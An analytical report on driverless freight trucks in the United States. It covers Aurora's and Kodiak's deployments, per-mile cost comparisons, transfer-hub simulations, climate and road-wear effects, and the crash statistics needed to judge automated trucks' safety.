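A couple of weeks after Aurora's launch, the truck maker Paccar, which owns Kenworth and Peterbilt, asked for observers to return to the cabs. Trucking Dive reports that Paccar was concerned about prototype parts in the trucks, and Transport Topics' *Aurora advances third-generation hardware work* (2026) describes the request as a setback for Aurora's ambitions. Aurora put a paid observer back behind the wheel of every truck but kept calling the trucks driverless because its system still did all the driving, as a spokesperson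 confirmed for Dallas Innovates' *Aurora Launches Driverless Runs Between Fort Worth and El Paso* (2025).

Aurora approved its trucks for night driving in July 2025. In October it added a route of about 600 miles from Fort Worth to El Paso, which takes ten hours and is hard for one human driver to finish in a day, according to Heavy Duty Trucking. By February 2026 it had ten routes, including a 1,000-mile route between Fort Worth and Phoenix. American hours-of-service limits don't let one driver go that far without a long rest. At the launch, Aurora had hoped to reach Phoenix by late 2025.

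Aurora intended its second-generation trucks, which use International's LT tractor, to run without an observer in the cab. It bought the tractors itself and had planned this since 2025. When it launched the trucks in July 2026, Aurora (2026) described operation "without a person behind the wheel" but did not explicitly say that the cabs were empty. Paccar still has no plans to take people out of its own automated trucks.

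Aurora's mileage has grown more slowly than its number of routes. FreightWaves' *Aurora expands driverless routes to El Paso* gives the total mileage for October 2025, and Aurora's *AUR Q4 2025 Earnings Call* (2026) gives the total for January.

| Date | Driverless miles since launch | Trucks |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | More than 100,000 | 5 |
| January 2026 | 250,000 | About 10, if Aurora met its target for the end of 2025 |
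| End of June 2026 | Nearly 440,000 | 25 in late July |

The trucks added about 150,000 miles in the three months or so to January, but only 190,000 in the five or six months after that. Monthly mileage therefore seems to have fallen from around 50,000 to around 35,000, while the number of routes tripled. Aurora may have been holding back until the new trucks were ready. In 2025, one truck covered nearly 18,000 miles in a month, which Aurora (2025) put at twice the industry average. Two trucks driving that much would have matched the whole fleet's monthly mileage in early 2026.

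By the same measure, 440,000 miles is about what one ordinary truck drives in four years, far too few to establish a crash rate. An observer was also in the cab for most of those miles.

Aurora aimed to have 200 driverless trucks in operation by the end of 2026. In late July it had 25, and only a handful of those were the new model. It expected 20 to 25 of the new trucks by the end of September, which left some 175 for the last three months of the year. Roush was working towards a rate of 1,000 trucks a year, at which it could build 175 in just over two months. But it was due to reach that rate only "later this year", so Aurora needed Roush to reach it early in the autumn and then had to put each truck to work almost as soon as it arrived. Demand looks like less of a constraint. Hirschbach Motor Lines, a trucking company that has worked with Aurora since its supervised trials, plans to buy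 500 trucks, although the agreement isn't binding.

### Kodiak and other developers

Kodiak removed people from the cab sooner than Aurora by avoiding public highways. Its customer Atlas Energy Solutions uses the trucks to carry sand for fracking in the Permian Basin, an oil region in Texas and New Mexico. The trucks run on private roads, where Atlas can carry heavier loads than public highways allow, according to MarketBeat's *Kodiak AI CEO*. A truck that stops in its lane is also much less dangerous there than on Interstate 45. Atlas had 10 trucks by the end of September 2025, out of an initial order of 100 (Kodiak AI (2025)). By the end of June 2026, Kodiak's customers had 35 (Kodiak AI (2026)), and by then Kodiak almost certainly had more trucks running with empty cabs than Aurora did.

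Kodiak planned to launch driverless service on public highways by the end of 2026. It tracks its progress by the share of claims in its safety case for which it considers the evidence materially complete. That share was 78% in November 2025, and Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak* (2026) reports that it reached 84% in February and 93% at the end of August. Between February and August it rose by about 1.4 percentage points a month. At that pace the remaining seven points would take until the end of January 2027, a month past its target, though Kodiak says it has scheduled all the remaining work. The share doesn't measure how safe the trucks are, and the last claims may be the hardest to support.

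On 29 September, *Kodiak ready to 'pull the driver' and launch unsupervised driverless trucks* (Hays, 2026) still gave the end of the year as the launch date for Kodiak's first driverless truck. The launch remained unconfirmed in early December.

Kodiak also reported in 2025 that a software update had cut its trucks' need for remote help by 53%. Without the number of requests per mile, though, we can't tell how many trucks one remote operator could look after.

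Volvo has the most direct solution to Aurora's trouble with Paccar because it also builds the truck. Its autonomous-vehicle division installs Aurora's system in the factory and plans to begin driverless operation in the first quarter of 2027. FleetOwner's *Autonomous notes* (2026) reported in October that Volvo and its partners had launched a service in Texas. Given the 2027 date, those trucks presumably still have safety drivers.

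Several earlier companies gave up. TuSimple sent a truck about 80 miles along Arizona roads with nobody aboard in December 2021, and later closed its American business. Waymo stopped most of its work on trucks in 2023 to concentrate on robotaxis. Paxton (2026), in *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026*, calls the industry of the early 2020s a graveyard of failed startups and research projects, and sees only "signs of life" now. The failures suggest that most of the difficulty in automating trucks, even on a known motorway, lies in rare events.

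Developers elsewhere have often made the task easier by limiting where or how the trucks drive. In 2025 Japan's government reserved a night-time lane for automated trucks on about 100 km of the Shin-Tomei Expressway, and the Japanese company T2 began commercial runs between the Tokyo and Osaka areas with drivers supervising. T2 aims to reach Level 4 in the 2027 financial year. A coal mine in Inner Mongolia began using 100 driverless electric trucks in May 2025, and the Chinese company Pony.ai has tested motorway convoys in which automated trucks follow one with a person on board. Einride, in Sweden, builds electric trucks without cabs, which travel slowly over short distances. By the end of 2025, none of these programmes was known to run single trucks over hundreds of miles of motorway without a safety driver.

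### What still stops the trucks

**Weather.** In October 2025 Aurora was still validating its trucks for rain and heavy wind, and in February 2026 it announced driverless running in bad weather. Fog, spray and snow shorten the range of lidar and cameras, so the truck has to slow down until it can stop within the distance it can see. On a wet road, with braking of 2.5 m/s² and a one-second response, a truck that can see 150 metres can safely travel at up to 56 mph. At 75 metres the limit falls to 38 mph, and faster traffic coming up behind becomes a danger. If visibility gets too poor, the dispatcher should keep the truck in the yard. Aurora reports that every driverless load has arrived on time, but that record is hard to interpret without knowing how many loads it held back or gave to human drivers.

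At roadworks, crews move lanes away from where the map shows them and often put concrete barriers where the shoulder was, which can leave the truck without an accurate map or a place to stop. The truck may also have to obey a worker with a flag. A developer can route trucks around roadworks it knows about, but a lane that a crew closes after the truck has set out is harder to handle.

When a trailer loses a tyre, a human driver can inspect the damage, set up warning triangles and perhaps drive slowly to a garage. A driverless truck has to wait for someone to come, which could take more than an hour on the road to El Paso. Its operator therefore needs repair crews along each route, which are easier to afford with fifty trucks on the route than with two. Breakdowns also pose a legal problem, because American rules on warning triangles were written on the assumption that a driver is there to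 put them out.

A police car making a traffic stop approaches from behind, where the trailer blocks the truck's view. The truck may not detect the police lights until the car moves out to one side, although microphones can pick up a siren sooner. Once the truck has pulled over, the officer needs someone to talk to and documents to check, so a remote operator has to answer promptly and be able to keep the truck from moving. Weigh stations raise similar problems on normal trips, and Aurora only recently began testing its trucks' ability to drive through them, with people supervising.

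**Fuelling.** A truck with two 120-gallon tanks that does about seven miles to the gallon can travel some 1,600 miles, enough to get from Fort Worth to Phoenix but not back without refuelling. In Aurora's trials, the truck drives itself to the pump and truck-stop staff fill the tank. Later, the company wants the truck to notify staff automatically when it arrives, and staff to send it off when they finish. Chris Urmson, Aurora's chief executive, argues that trucks have an advantage over robotaxis because truck stops already line the motorways, while robotaxis need new depots. In July 2026 these trials were still supervised, so driverless trucks had to refuel at the ends of their routes.

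## What driverless trucks change in the cost of freight

Running a heavy truck in the United States cost an average of $2.336 a mile in 2025, the highest figure the American Transportation Research Institute has recorded in its annual reports on trucking companies' costs (ATRI, 2026). FleetOwner's *Trucking operational costs hit record $2.336 per mile, ATRI reports* gives the breakdown.

| Item | Cost per mile | Share |
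|---|---|---|
| Driver's wages | $0.818 | 35% |
| Driver's benefits | $0.210 | 9% |
| Fuel | $0.482 | 21% |
| Truck and trailer | $0.404 | 17% |
| Repair and maintenance | $0.215 | 9% |
| Insurance premiums | $0.106 | 5% |
| Tyres | $0.050 | 2% |
| Tolls | $0.043 | 2% |
| Permits | $0.008 | Under 1% |
| Total | $2.336 | 100% |

Driver wages and benefits come to $1.028 a mile, or 44% of the total cost, close to the driver's 42% share on a standard Munich bus. ATRI's *Analysis of the Operational Costs of Trucking* (2026) reports that the average truck travels 85,991 miles a year, so its driver costs about $88,000 a year.

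A driverless truck saves the driver's wages, and it can keep moving when a human driver would have to rest. The wage saving depends on what the replacement for the driver costs, and the extra hours are worth something only if the company can fill them with paying loads.

### What replaces the driver's pay

Axios' *The math is improving for autonomous trucks* (2026) reports estimates from Goldman Sachs. An ordinary tractor costs about $200,000, and self-driving equipment adds $125,000 to $150,000. Over five years at average mileage, the equipment costs 29 to 35 cents a mile, about a third of the cost of a driver.

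Support staff can cost more than the equipment. If a remote operator costs $50 an hour and trucks travel at 60 mph, the operator adds 83 cents a mile when watching one truck and 8 cents when watching ten. Sending a crew to a truck might cost $1,000, which is 20 cents a mile if it happens every 5,000 miles and 2 cents if it happens every 50,000. Aurora expects both costs to fall steeply as its system improves, but in 2025 each of its remote operators still looked after only a few trucks.

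Goldman put the full cost of a driverless truck at about $8.60 a mile in May 2026, nearly four times that of a truck with a driver. It expects driverless trucks to become the cheaper option in 2028 and to cost perhaps $2 a mile by 2035. Bot Auto, led by the former TuSimple executive Xiaodi Hou, reports that it has already spent less than that, $1.89 a mile, on its first commercial delivery without a safety driver, a 230-mile run between Houston and Dallas. A company can make one trip look cheap by leaving out the cost of engineers and idle trucks, which Goldman's figure may include. Bot Auto also compared its cost with a national average of $2.26, although trucks cost less to run in the South-Central states, where it operates, than in any other region.

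### Driving past the eleven-hour limit

According to TechSpot, American rules let a truck driver drive for 11 hours within a 14-hour window, with a half-hour break after eight hours, and then require 10 hours of rest. The 1,000-mile trip from Fort Worth to Phoenix takes about 15 hours of driving, so with the required stops one driver needs around 26 hours. A driverless truck could arrive 11 hours sooner.

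Aurora's *Investor Presentation* (2026) estimates costs and profits on this lane in an "illustrative" case study. Aurora assumes that a solo driver makes three trips a week and a driverless truck makes eight, and that customers pay $2.05 a mile for both. Under these assumptions, going driverless would cut the cost from $1.99 to $1.84 a mile and raise weekly profit per truck from $185 to $1,695. Aurora also estimates the effect of each change separately.

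| Weekly profit per truck | Three trips | Eight trips |
|---|---|---|
| At $1.99 a mile | $185 | $493 |
| At $1.84 a mile | $636 | $1,695 |

Cheaper miles alone add $451 and extra trips alone add $308. Together they add $1,510, more than the sum of the two, because the extra miles also earn the higher margin. Aurora presents this as an increase of 816%, which is so large mainly because the starting figure is only $185. Even $185 may be too high, since Aurora assumed a 3% margin for the company with a human driver, while truckload carriers (those that fill a whole trailer for one customer) lost an average of 2.3% in 2024, according to Soland in *US report shows surging non-fuel costs*.

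Three trips a week is a fair baseline for a solo driver, since it amounts to 3,000 miles, nearly double what the average American truck covers. But a carrier can already keep a truck moving past one driver's 11-hour limit by having two drivers take turns, and Aurora doesn't compare its truck with a two-driver team.

Eight trips a week is much harder to believe. The driving would take 120 of the week's 168 hours, leaving six hours per trip for everything else, including fuel, inspections, repairs, bad weather and waiting for a load. A truck can avoid waiting at the loading bay by dropping one trailer and picking up another, but then the carrier needs more trailers per truck. Aurora says that bad weather restricted its driverless operations in Texas about 40% of the time in 2025. If a truck could run only 60% of the time, eight trips would become fewer than five. Aurora has since approved its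 trucks for rain, fog and heavy wind, which should greatly reduce the time lost to weather.

Actual use so far is about half of what the case study assumes. The Aurora trucks that work for the carrier Werner average just over 4,000 miles a week (MarketBeat (2026)). Aurora's revenue forecast implies a similar figure. The company expects 200 trucks to bring in about $80 million a year, or $400,000 each, which at $2 a mile is 200,000 miles a year, or about 3,850 a week. At 4,000 miles a week, the profit in the case study would be about $850, still far more than $185, but the company needs a paying load in both directions to earn it. One empty trip in eight would cost $2,050 in revenue, more than the profit from a perfect week.

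Hard use also wears trucks out. Repairs and tyres cost 26.5 cents a mile, and driving more miles a week doesn't lower that rate. At 8,000 miles a week they would cost about $110,000 a year, against $23,000 for an average truck, and the truck would pass a million miles in under two and a half years. The carrier would spread interest and other yearly costs over more miles, a saving Aurora left out of its estimate, but it would have to replace the truck much sooner.

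### The Ryder simulations

Few customers can fill a truck in both directions on one busy lane. *Optimizing Autonomous Transfer Hub Networks* (Lee, Dalmeijer and colleagues, 2024) studies a more typical problem, using data representative of the dedicated trucking business of Ryder, a large American logistics company. The study used 6,842 loads from four weeks in October 2019, averaging 242 miles. Ryder could not find return loads for any of them, so each truck drove home empty.

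The researchers placed 100 transfer hubs around the country and used an optimisation program to choose which loads should go through them and which should stay with a human driver for the whole trip. They assumed that a driverless mile costs 25% or 40% less than one with a driver, that loading and unloading at a hub take half an hour each, and that pick-up times can move by an hour either way. The total saving ranged from 20%, with 50 driverless trucks and the 25% reduction, to 37%, with 250 trucks and the 40% reduction. Most of the saving came from the first 100 trucks.

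With 100 trucks and the 25% discount, costs fell by 25.2%. About half of that, 13.0 percentage points, came from driving less. A driverless truck doesn't have to return to a home base, so it can pick up the next load wherever it is, at any hour. Only 29% of the driverless trucks' mileage was empty, compared with 50% before. The other 12.2 points came from the lower cost per mile, which the researchers attribute to labour. Each driverless truck covered about 4,000 miles a week, much like Werner's.

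The savings were fairly robust to delays and smaller networks. With loading and unloading raised to two hours each, the program sent fewer loads through the hubs, but the total saving fell only modestly. Halving the number of hubs still left a saving of at least 19.7%. Confining each truck to loads that started in one state cut the saving more, to between 13 and 21%.

But these loads were unusually wasteful. In *Optimizing Freight Operations for Autonomous Transfer Hub Networks* (2021), by Dalmeijer and Van Hentenryck, such orders made up 24% of a sample from the Southeast and 53% of its empty mileage. If a company saved 25% on a quarter of its business and nothing on the rest, its total costs would fall by about 6%. The real figure should be higher, since other loads would also gain from cheaper miles. But a carrier that already fills its trucks both ways has much less to gain from scheduling.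 The model also leaves out the cost of building and staffing the hubs. And some of the scheduling gain doesn't need automation, because human drivers could pass trailers in relays and still sleep at home.

The consultancy Roland Berger had earlier estimated savings of 22 to 40% for the same system of hubs. The similar range is weak confirmation, because Roland Berger compared the costs of individual trips and used only three examples. As Dalmeijer and Van Hentenryck point out, it also ignored the empty miles a driverless truck must drive to reach its next load. In the main Ryder scenario, about half the saving came from cutting empty mileage.

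### Aurora's prices and losses

Aurora hauls freight itself and aims to earn more than $2 a mile. From 2027, it plans to phase in a second model, in which the customer buys and runs the truck and pays Aurora more than $0.85 a mile for the driving system and support. CFi.CN's *Aurora二季巨亏2.7亿 自动驾驶卡车每英里定价曝光* (2026), a Chinese financial report, gives both targets.

The haulage price covers the truck, fuel, maintenance and insurance as well as the automation. By ATRI's averages, everything except the driver costs $1.308 a mile. A price of $2 a mile would leave 69 cents for sensors, computers, remote operators, inspections, roadside crews and any profit. The $0.85 price must cover the same automation and support, but the customer pays the other costs.

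At $0.85 a mile, a carrier that saved the whole $1.028 would cut its costs by 18 cents a mile, or 8%. According to Quartr's *Aurora Innovation (AUR) 47th Annual Raymond James Institutional Investor Conference summary*, Aurora also promises about 15 cents of indirect savings, which would bring the reduction to 14%. Both figures are well below the 25% discount that Lee and colleagues treated as conservative. With a 10% discount, their schedule for 100 trucks would still save about 18%, but nearly three-quarters of that would come from driving fewer miles, so for loads like Ryder's, better scheduling could matter more than the driver's pay.

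Aurora still spends far more than it earns. It took in $2 million and lost $270 million in the second quarter of 2026, Transport Topics reports. In the third quarter it took in $3 million and lost $234 million, according to Quartr's *Aurora Innovation*. Providing the service cost $8 million that quarter, so Aurora was losing money on deliveries even before it paid for research. It now expects revenue of about $9 million for the year, down from the $14 million to $16 million it forecast in July, and has moved its target of 200 driverless trucks from December to the end of February 2027. Production of its new trucks was about six weeks behind plan. Early in the year, Aurora had also cut its driverless fleet to free trucks for testing new routes, according to its *4Q25 Shareholder Letter*.

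Research and administration cost Aurora about $250 million a quarter, or $1 billion a year. If Aurora earned 85 cents a mile and kept 40 cents of it after paying for equipment and support, its trucks would need to drive 2.5 billion miles a year to cover those costs. That would take about 12,000 trucks, each driving 4,000 miles a week. Aurora hopes to have more than 1,000 trucks by the end of 2027 and 30,000 by the end of 2030, so investors will have to cover its losses for years even if everything goes to plan.

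### Who keeps the saving

At the planned price, the developer, Aurora, would receive 85 cents of the $1.028 a mile that used to pay the driver, and the carrier would keep 18 cents. Aurora can charge that much as long as few companies sell a working system. If Kodiak, Bot Auto and others also offer one, the price should fall towards the cost of providing it.

Carriers probably won't keep their share for long either. Trucking companies compete hard on price, as their negative margins in 2024 suggest. Once several carriers on a lane have driverless trucks, one will cut its rates to win business. The carriers that adopt first would benefit most. In Aurora's case study, customers pay the same $2.05 as before, so they gain only faster delivery.

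Savings from driverless trucks would reach shoppers last, and each shopper would save little. A report that Aurora commissioned from the consultancy Steer projects that consumers will save $9 billion a year by 2035 if deployment goes quickly, according to FreightWaves' *Self-driving trucks could deliver $9 billion in annual consumer savings, report finds*. That is less than 1% of the trucking industry's revenue, and about $26 a year for each American.

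*Going driverless would drop trucking insurance 40%* (Cannon, 2026) describes another of the report's projections. A 40% cut in premiums would save about 4 cents a mile, but fewer crashes may not be enough to achieve it. ATRI notes that premiums rose by 3.9% in 2025 although crash rates had fallen, because the cost of each crash and lawsuit payouts kept growing.

### More trucks and fewer trains

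Cheaper trucking would put more freight on the road. If rates fell by 10%, and each 1% cut raised truck mileage by 0.5 to 1%, total mileage would rise by 5 to 10%. Better scheduling would reduce mileage. In the Ryder simulation, total distance fell by 13%, so the volume of that kind of freight could grow by about 15% before trucks drove more than they do now. Carriers with few empty miles to cut would have less room for growth.

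Some of the new freight would come from trains. An industry speaker in FreightWaves' *Autonomous trucks in the long run* already expects loads to move from other kinds of transport. Railways would be most at risk on long hauls, where they compete best and where the 11-hour limit now slows trucks down. Aurora expects hauls of more than 1,000 miles to make up 43% of the mileage it could serve by early 2028. Suppose a train is 15% cheaper than a truck on such a route. A 10% cut in truck rates would shrink the gap to less than 6%, and with the truck also arriving half a day sooner than it does now, many customers would switch.

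Scientific American's *Self-Driving Trucks Claim Climate Benefits* reports that developers have nevertheless told federal regulators that driverless trucks are good for the climate. Aurora claims fuel savings of up to 32%. Smoother driving does save fuel, and a company that isn't paying a driver by the hour or mile can run its trucks more slowly. But a freight train uses about a quarter to a third as much fuel as a truck to move the same load. A load that switched from rail to a driverless truck would therefore burn two to three times as much fuel, even if Aurora achieved the full 32%.

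Total emissions could still fall if enough trucks saved fuel. If all trucks used 10% less fuel, the savings would offset the added emissions from a shift of freight from rail to road equal to roughly 15% of present truck freight, provided that cheaper trucking created no other new traffic. The climate effect therefore depends on how much fuel driverless trucks save in ordinary service and how many customers switch from rail, both of which are still uncertain.

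Moving freight through hubs with driverless trucks appears to increase road wear. Engineers' usual rule of thumb is that damage rises with the fourth power of the weight on each axle, so an empty truck weighing 35,000 pounds does about 4% as much damage as the same truck loaded to 80,000 pounds. Cutting empty miles therefore barely reduces road wear, while going through hubs makes loaded trips longer. In the Ryder scenario with 100 driverless trucks, loaded distance rises by about 16% even though total distance falls. If every load were at full weight, road wear would rise by about 14% for the same freight.

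This weakens the claim that cheaper freight is a public benefit, because any extra wear, emissions and traffic would fall on other people unless taxes made the companies pay for them. Fuel tax does this badly. The federal diesel tax is 24.4 cents a gallon, or about 3.5 cents a mile for a truck that gets seven miles to the gallon. If the truck used 20% less fuel, the company would pay only 2.8 cents a mile for the same road damage. A charge based on distance and axle weight would avoid that problem and make carriers account for road damage when competing with rail.

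## What the safety evidence shows for cars, trucks and buses

If driverless trucks and buses crashed less often than those with human drivers, most of the benefit would go to people outside the companies that run them. A simple formula gives its size:

lives saved = miles automated × current death rate per mile × share of deaths avoided

Federal statistics give American death rates and the number of miles that automation could take over. The share of deaths that automation would prevent is much harder to establish. Only robotaxis have driven enough miles without a human driver for anyone to measure something close to it.

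### Deaths by type of vehicle

Crashes on American roads killed 39,254 people in 2024, according to *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026) from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). About 38% of those killed were outside any enclosed vehicle, mostly pedestrians and motorcyclists, so counting only deaths among a vehicle's occupants misses much of the harm. The table therefore counts every vehicle in a fatal crash, regardless of who died. Each fatal crash kills 1.08 people on average, so there are slightly more deaths than fatal crashes.

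| Vehicle | Miles a year | Vehicles in fatal crashes | Per 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars, SUVs, pickups and vans, 2024 | 2,924 billion | About 42,000 | 1.45 |
| Large trucks, 2024 | 330 billion | 5,218 | 1.58 |
| All buses, 2022 | 18 billion | 213 | 1.15 |
| Transit buses only, 2022 | About 2 billion | 74 | 3.7 |

The mileage for cars comes from NHTSA's *Quick Facts 2024*. The count of cars in fatal crashes is an estimate based on the number of drunk drivers in those crashes, about 9,100, and their share of drivers, which was 25% for cars and 19% for light trucks. The truck figures come from NHTSA's *Large Trucks* (2026) and cover all trucks over 10,000 pounds, including many delivery trucks.

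The bus figures come from the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates truck and bus companies. The mileage is from its *2024 Pocket Guide to Large Truck and Bus Statistics* and the crash data from its *Large Truck and Bus Crash Facts 2022*. The mileage for transit buses is only a rough figure, so the rate of 3.7 is rough too. A high rate is plausible because transit buses spend all day on busy streets among people on foot.

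Which type of vehicle is deadliest depends on the measure. Cars account for the most deaths in total because Americans drive about nine times as many miles in them as in large trucks. Transit buses have the most deaths per vehicle-mile. Trucks look safest if only occupants count, with 0.28 deaths per 100 million miles against 1.05 for passenger cars, but 83% of the people who died in truck crashes in 2024 were not in the truck.

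Buses are safest per passenger-mile because each one carries many people. Infoplease's *Most Dangerous Mode of Transportation* gives National Safety Council figures for 2000 of 0.05 passenger deaths per 100 million passenger-miles on buses and 0.80 in cars, a ratio of 16. Streetsblog California's *Will ‘Autonomous’ Buses Force Drivers Out of a Job* cites studies that put the ratio at 60. Both ratios leave out the people a bus hits. If a transit bus carries ten people on average and a car 1.5, the rates in the table come to 0.37 fatal crashes per 100 million passenger-miles for the bus and 0.97 for the car, a smaller ratio of 2.6.

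If automated vehicles took over a tenth of each group's mileage and avoided half of the fatal crashes on those miles, they would prevent about 2,100 fatal crashes a year among cars, 260 among trucks and 10 among buses. Measured by the number of fatal crashes prevented, cars are the obvious priority.

The answer is different if we are choosing where to install the next thousand driving systems. A thousand household cars, each driving the average 10,300 miles a year, are in about 0.15 fatal crashes a year. A thousand trucks driving the industry average of 86,000 miles each are in about 1.4, and a thousand transit buses driving 34,000 miles each are in about 1.2. A system installed in a truck or bus could prevent eight or nine times as many deaths as the same system in a family car. This is probably the best safety argument for putting trucks and buses first, but it applies only to the comparison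 with privately owned cars. A system in a robotaxi that drove 60,000 miles a year would come fairly close to one in a bus in the number of deaths it could prevent.

Human drivers are also getting safer, which leaves less room for automation to improve safety. NHTSA's *Early Estimates of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate by Sub-Categories* (2026) estimates that deaths fell to 36,640 in 2025, and that the rate fell from 1.19 per 100 million miles in 2024 to 1.10 in 2025. Its *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) gives a rate of 0.99 for the first quarter of 2026.

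### The claim that human error causes 94% of crashes

Advocates of automation often say that human error causes 94% of crashes, but this misreads a federal survey of 5,470 crashes between 2005 and 2007. Investigators gave each crash one "critical reason", the last failure in the chain of events that led to it, and in 94% of cases that failure was a driver's. NHTSA warned readers not to treat the critical reason as the cause. For example, if a driver misses a stop sign behind an overgrown tree, the critical reason is the driver's mistake, even though trimming the tree could have prevented the crash.

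Automating a vehicle also replaces only one of the drivers in a collision. For 63% of the large trucks in fatal crashes in 2022, FMCSA recorded the critical event as another vehicle, a person, an animal or an object in the truck's lane or moving into it. For 24%, it was the truck's own movement or loss of control. In about a fifth of fatal crashes between a truck and one other vehicle in 2024, the front of the other vehicle hit the back of the truck, which better software in the truck can do little to prevent.

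Automation also has less room to improve on truck drivers than on car drivers. Only 4% of truck drivers in fatal crashes in 2024 were over the legal alcohol limit for car drivers. Police or investigators recorded a driver-related factor, such as speeding or inattention, for 33% of truck drivers in fatal crashes, compared with 54% of passenger vehicle drivers.

Software also makes mistakes. In 6.3% of the two-vehicle fatal crashes, the truck had stopped in the road, and a driverless truck that stops in its lane when something fails could add to that number. But an automated vehicle can sometimes avoid a crash that someone else starts, so 94% isn't an upper limit on the share of crashes that automation could prevent. That share has to be found by measuring what automated vehicles do.

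### Waymo's 271 million miles

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's robotaxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo reports that they had 95% fewer crashes that seriously injured or killed someone than human drivers would have had over the same distance. Its figures imply about 58 such crashes for human drivers and three for the robotaxis, one in Phoenix and two in San Francisco. Because three is such a small number, the true reduction may be anywhere from about 85 to 99%. The robotaxis also had 82% fewer crashes with any injury and 82% fewer that set off an airbag. Those results are less uncertain because they are based on hundreds of crashes.

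Waymo's researchers built the human benchmark from police crash records and official mileage estimates for the counties where its cars run, counting only passenger vehicles and leaving out motorways. They gave more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most, because dense districts tend to have more crashes per mile. They also raised the human injury rate because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are never reported to police. They made no such correction for serious injuries or airbag deployments, which if anything makes human drivers look safer than they are. Waymo's own count includes crashes that were someone else's fault.

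The researchers also count crashed vehicles instead of crashes. Suppose two human-driven cars each travel 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. A robotaxi that crashes once in 100 miles has done no worse, yet it would look twice as dangerous if compared with the human figure of one crash per 200 miles.

Kusano and colleagues published this method in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025, in a study of the first 56.7 million miles. At the current benchmark rate, human drivers would have had about 12 serious crashes over that distance. The journal's reviewers checked the method, but nearly four-fifths of the mileage in today's figures is newer than the study.

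Quartz lists the usual criticisms: the cars keep to urban roads that Waymo has already mapped, the worst crashes are rare, and most of the data come from Waymo or its partners. The benchmark only partly addresses the first. It compares drivers in the same districts, but its mileage data are annual averages, so it can't adjust for the higher crash rates late at night. None of the five cities gets much snow. The results apply to city streets in mild climates, and Waymo doesn't claim that they apply more widely.

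Fatal crashes are too rare to show yet whether Waymo's cars are in fewer of them than human drivers. At the national rate of 1.45 per 100 million miles, human drivers would be in about four fatal crashes over 271 million miles. If Waymo's cars had been in one or two, the difference could be due to chance. Waymo says it does not yet have the mileage for a separate result on deaths. Its category of serious injuries includes deaths, however, so a system that caused few injuries but many deaths would still show up there.

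Waymo supplies the crash data, but federal rules require the reports, and anyone can download the files and repeat the calculation. Carol Flannagan, a University of Michigan researcher quoted in Waymo (2026), thinks the consistent results across cities strengthen the conclusions. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared insurance claims over 25 million miles and found 92% fewer bodily injury claims for Waymo than for human drivers. The reduction was 90% when the comparison was limited to human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021, so Waymo's advantage can't come mainly from having newer vehicles.

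The airbags in Waymo's own cars went off 95% less often than the benchmark predicts. Airbags go off whether or not anyone is on board, so this comparison addresses another objection, that a robotaxi driving empty has nobody inside to hurt.

The breakdown by crash type, which covers crashes with any injury, is the most useful part for judging what might happen with trucks and buses.

| Type of crash | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
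|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at junctions | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| One vehicle runs into the back of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | 82% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |

Waymo's safety record is weak evidence about trucks. Nearly half of the injury crashes that Waymo avoided were at junctions, which motorways don't have. The smallest reduction was in rear-end collisions, which matter a great deal on motorways. Trucks also take much longer to stop than cars.

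The robotaxi results are more encouraging for city buses, which meet the same junctions, pedestrians and cyclists. But Waymo's mileage doesn't show how well software drives a long, heavy vehicle with standing passengers.

### How far trucks must drive to prove themselves

Waymo's cars had no serious crashes in their first 5.4 million miles in Atlanta. Human drivers crashing at the benchmark rate would be expected to have 1.2 over that distance, and would have a 30% chance of having none. The "rule of three" gives the level of risk that a record with no serious crashes can rule out.

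If crashes happen at random at a rate of λ per mile, the chance of none in N miles is e^(−λN). That chance falls to 5% when λN is about 3, so after N miles without a crash, the 95% upper confidence limit on the rate is about 3/N.

Aurora's trucks had driven nearly 440,000 miles by the end of June 2026, mostly with an observer in the cab. Assuming they were in no fatal crash, the upper limit on their fatal crash rate is 3/440,000 per mile, or about 680 per 100 million miles. That is more than 400 times the rate for trucks with human drivers. The mileage alone is too low to rule out a rate that high, though nobody thinks Aurora's trucks are that dangerous. The table uses NHTSA's rates for 2024 to show how few crashes to expect over such a short distance.

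| Type of crash | Human-driven trucks, per 100 million miles | Expected in 440,000 miles | Clean miles needed to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any that police record | 166 | 0.73 | 1.8 million |
| With an injury | 37 | 0.16 | 8.2 million |
| Fatal | 1.58 | 0.007 | 190 million |

An ordinary truck driver would have an 85% chance of covering Aurora's total distance without an injury crash. Aurora would need to drive about 190 million miles without a fatal crash to show that its trucks' fatal crash rate is no worse than that of human drivers. A fleet of 200 trucks, each driving 4,000 miles a week, would take more than four and a half years to cover that distance, and 1,000 trucks would take about 11 months. With 200 trucks, evidence on injury crashes would take about ten weeks.

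Even 190 million miles may be too few for a company whose trucks stay on interstates. Trucks do much of their driving on interstates, but only a quarter of fatal truck crashes happen there. If interstates carry 40% of truck mileage, human drivers have about 1 fatal crash per 100 million miles on them, and the company would need 300 million miles without a fatal crash.

The test is also hard for a good system to pass. If driverless trucks had 80% fewer fatal crashes than human drivers, they would still have only a 55% chance of driving 190 million miles without one. A single fatal crash, even if it was entirely the other driver's fault, would raise the distance needed to about 300 million miles.

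Self-driving trucks limited to interstates can also prevent only the deaths that happen there. Crashes with large trucks killed 5,340 people in 2024. If a quarter of them died on interstates, self-driving trucks could save at most about 1,300 lives a year, or 3% of all road deaths.

### Safety cases and replays of past crashes

Developers can't drive hundreds of millions of miles before they deploy a truck, so they rely on safety cases. They list what could go wrong, such as a burst tyre or a failed sensor, set a standard for how the truck must respond, and collect evidence from analysis, test tracks, simulation and supervised driving. This can uncover a dangerous fault that would not show up in a short record without crashes. It also lets a company judge each new version of its software, whereas a crash record mixes old versions with new ones.

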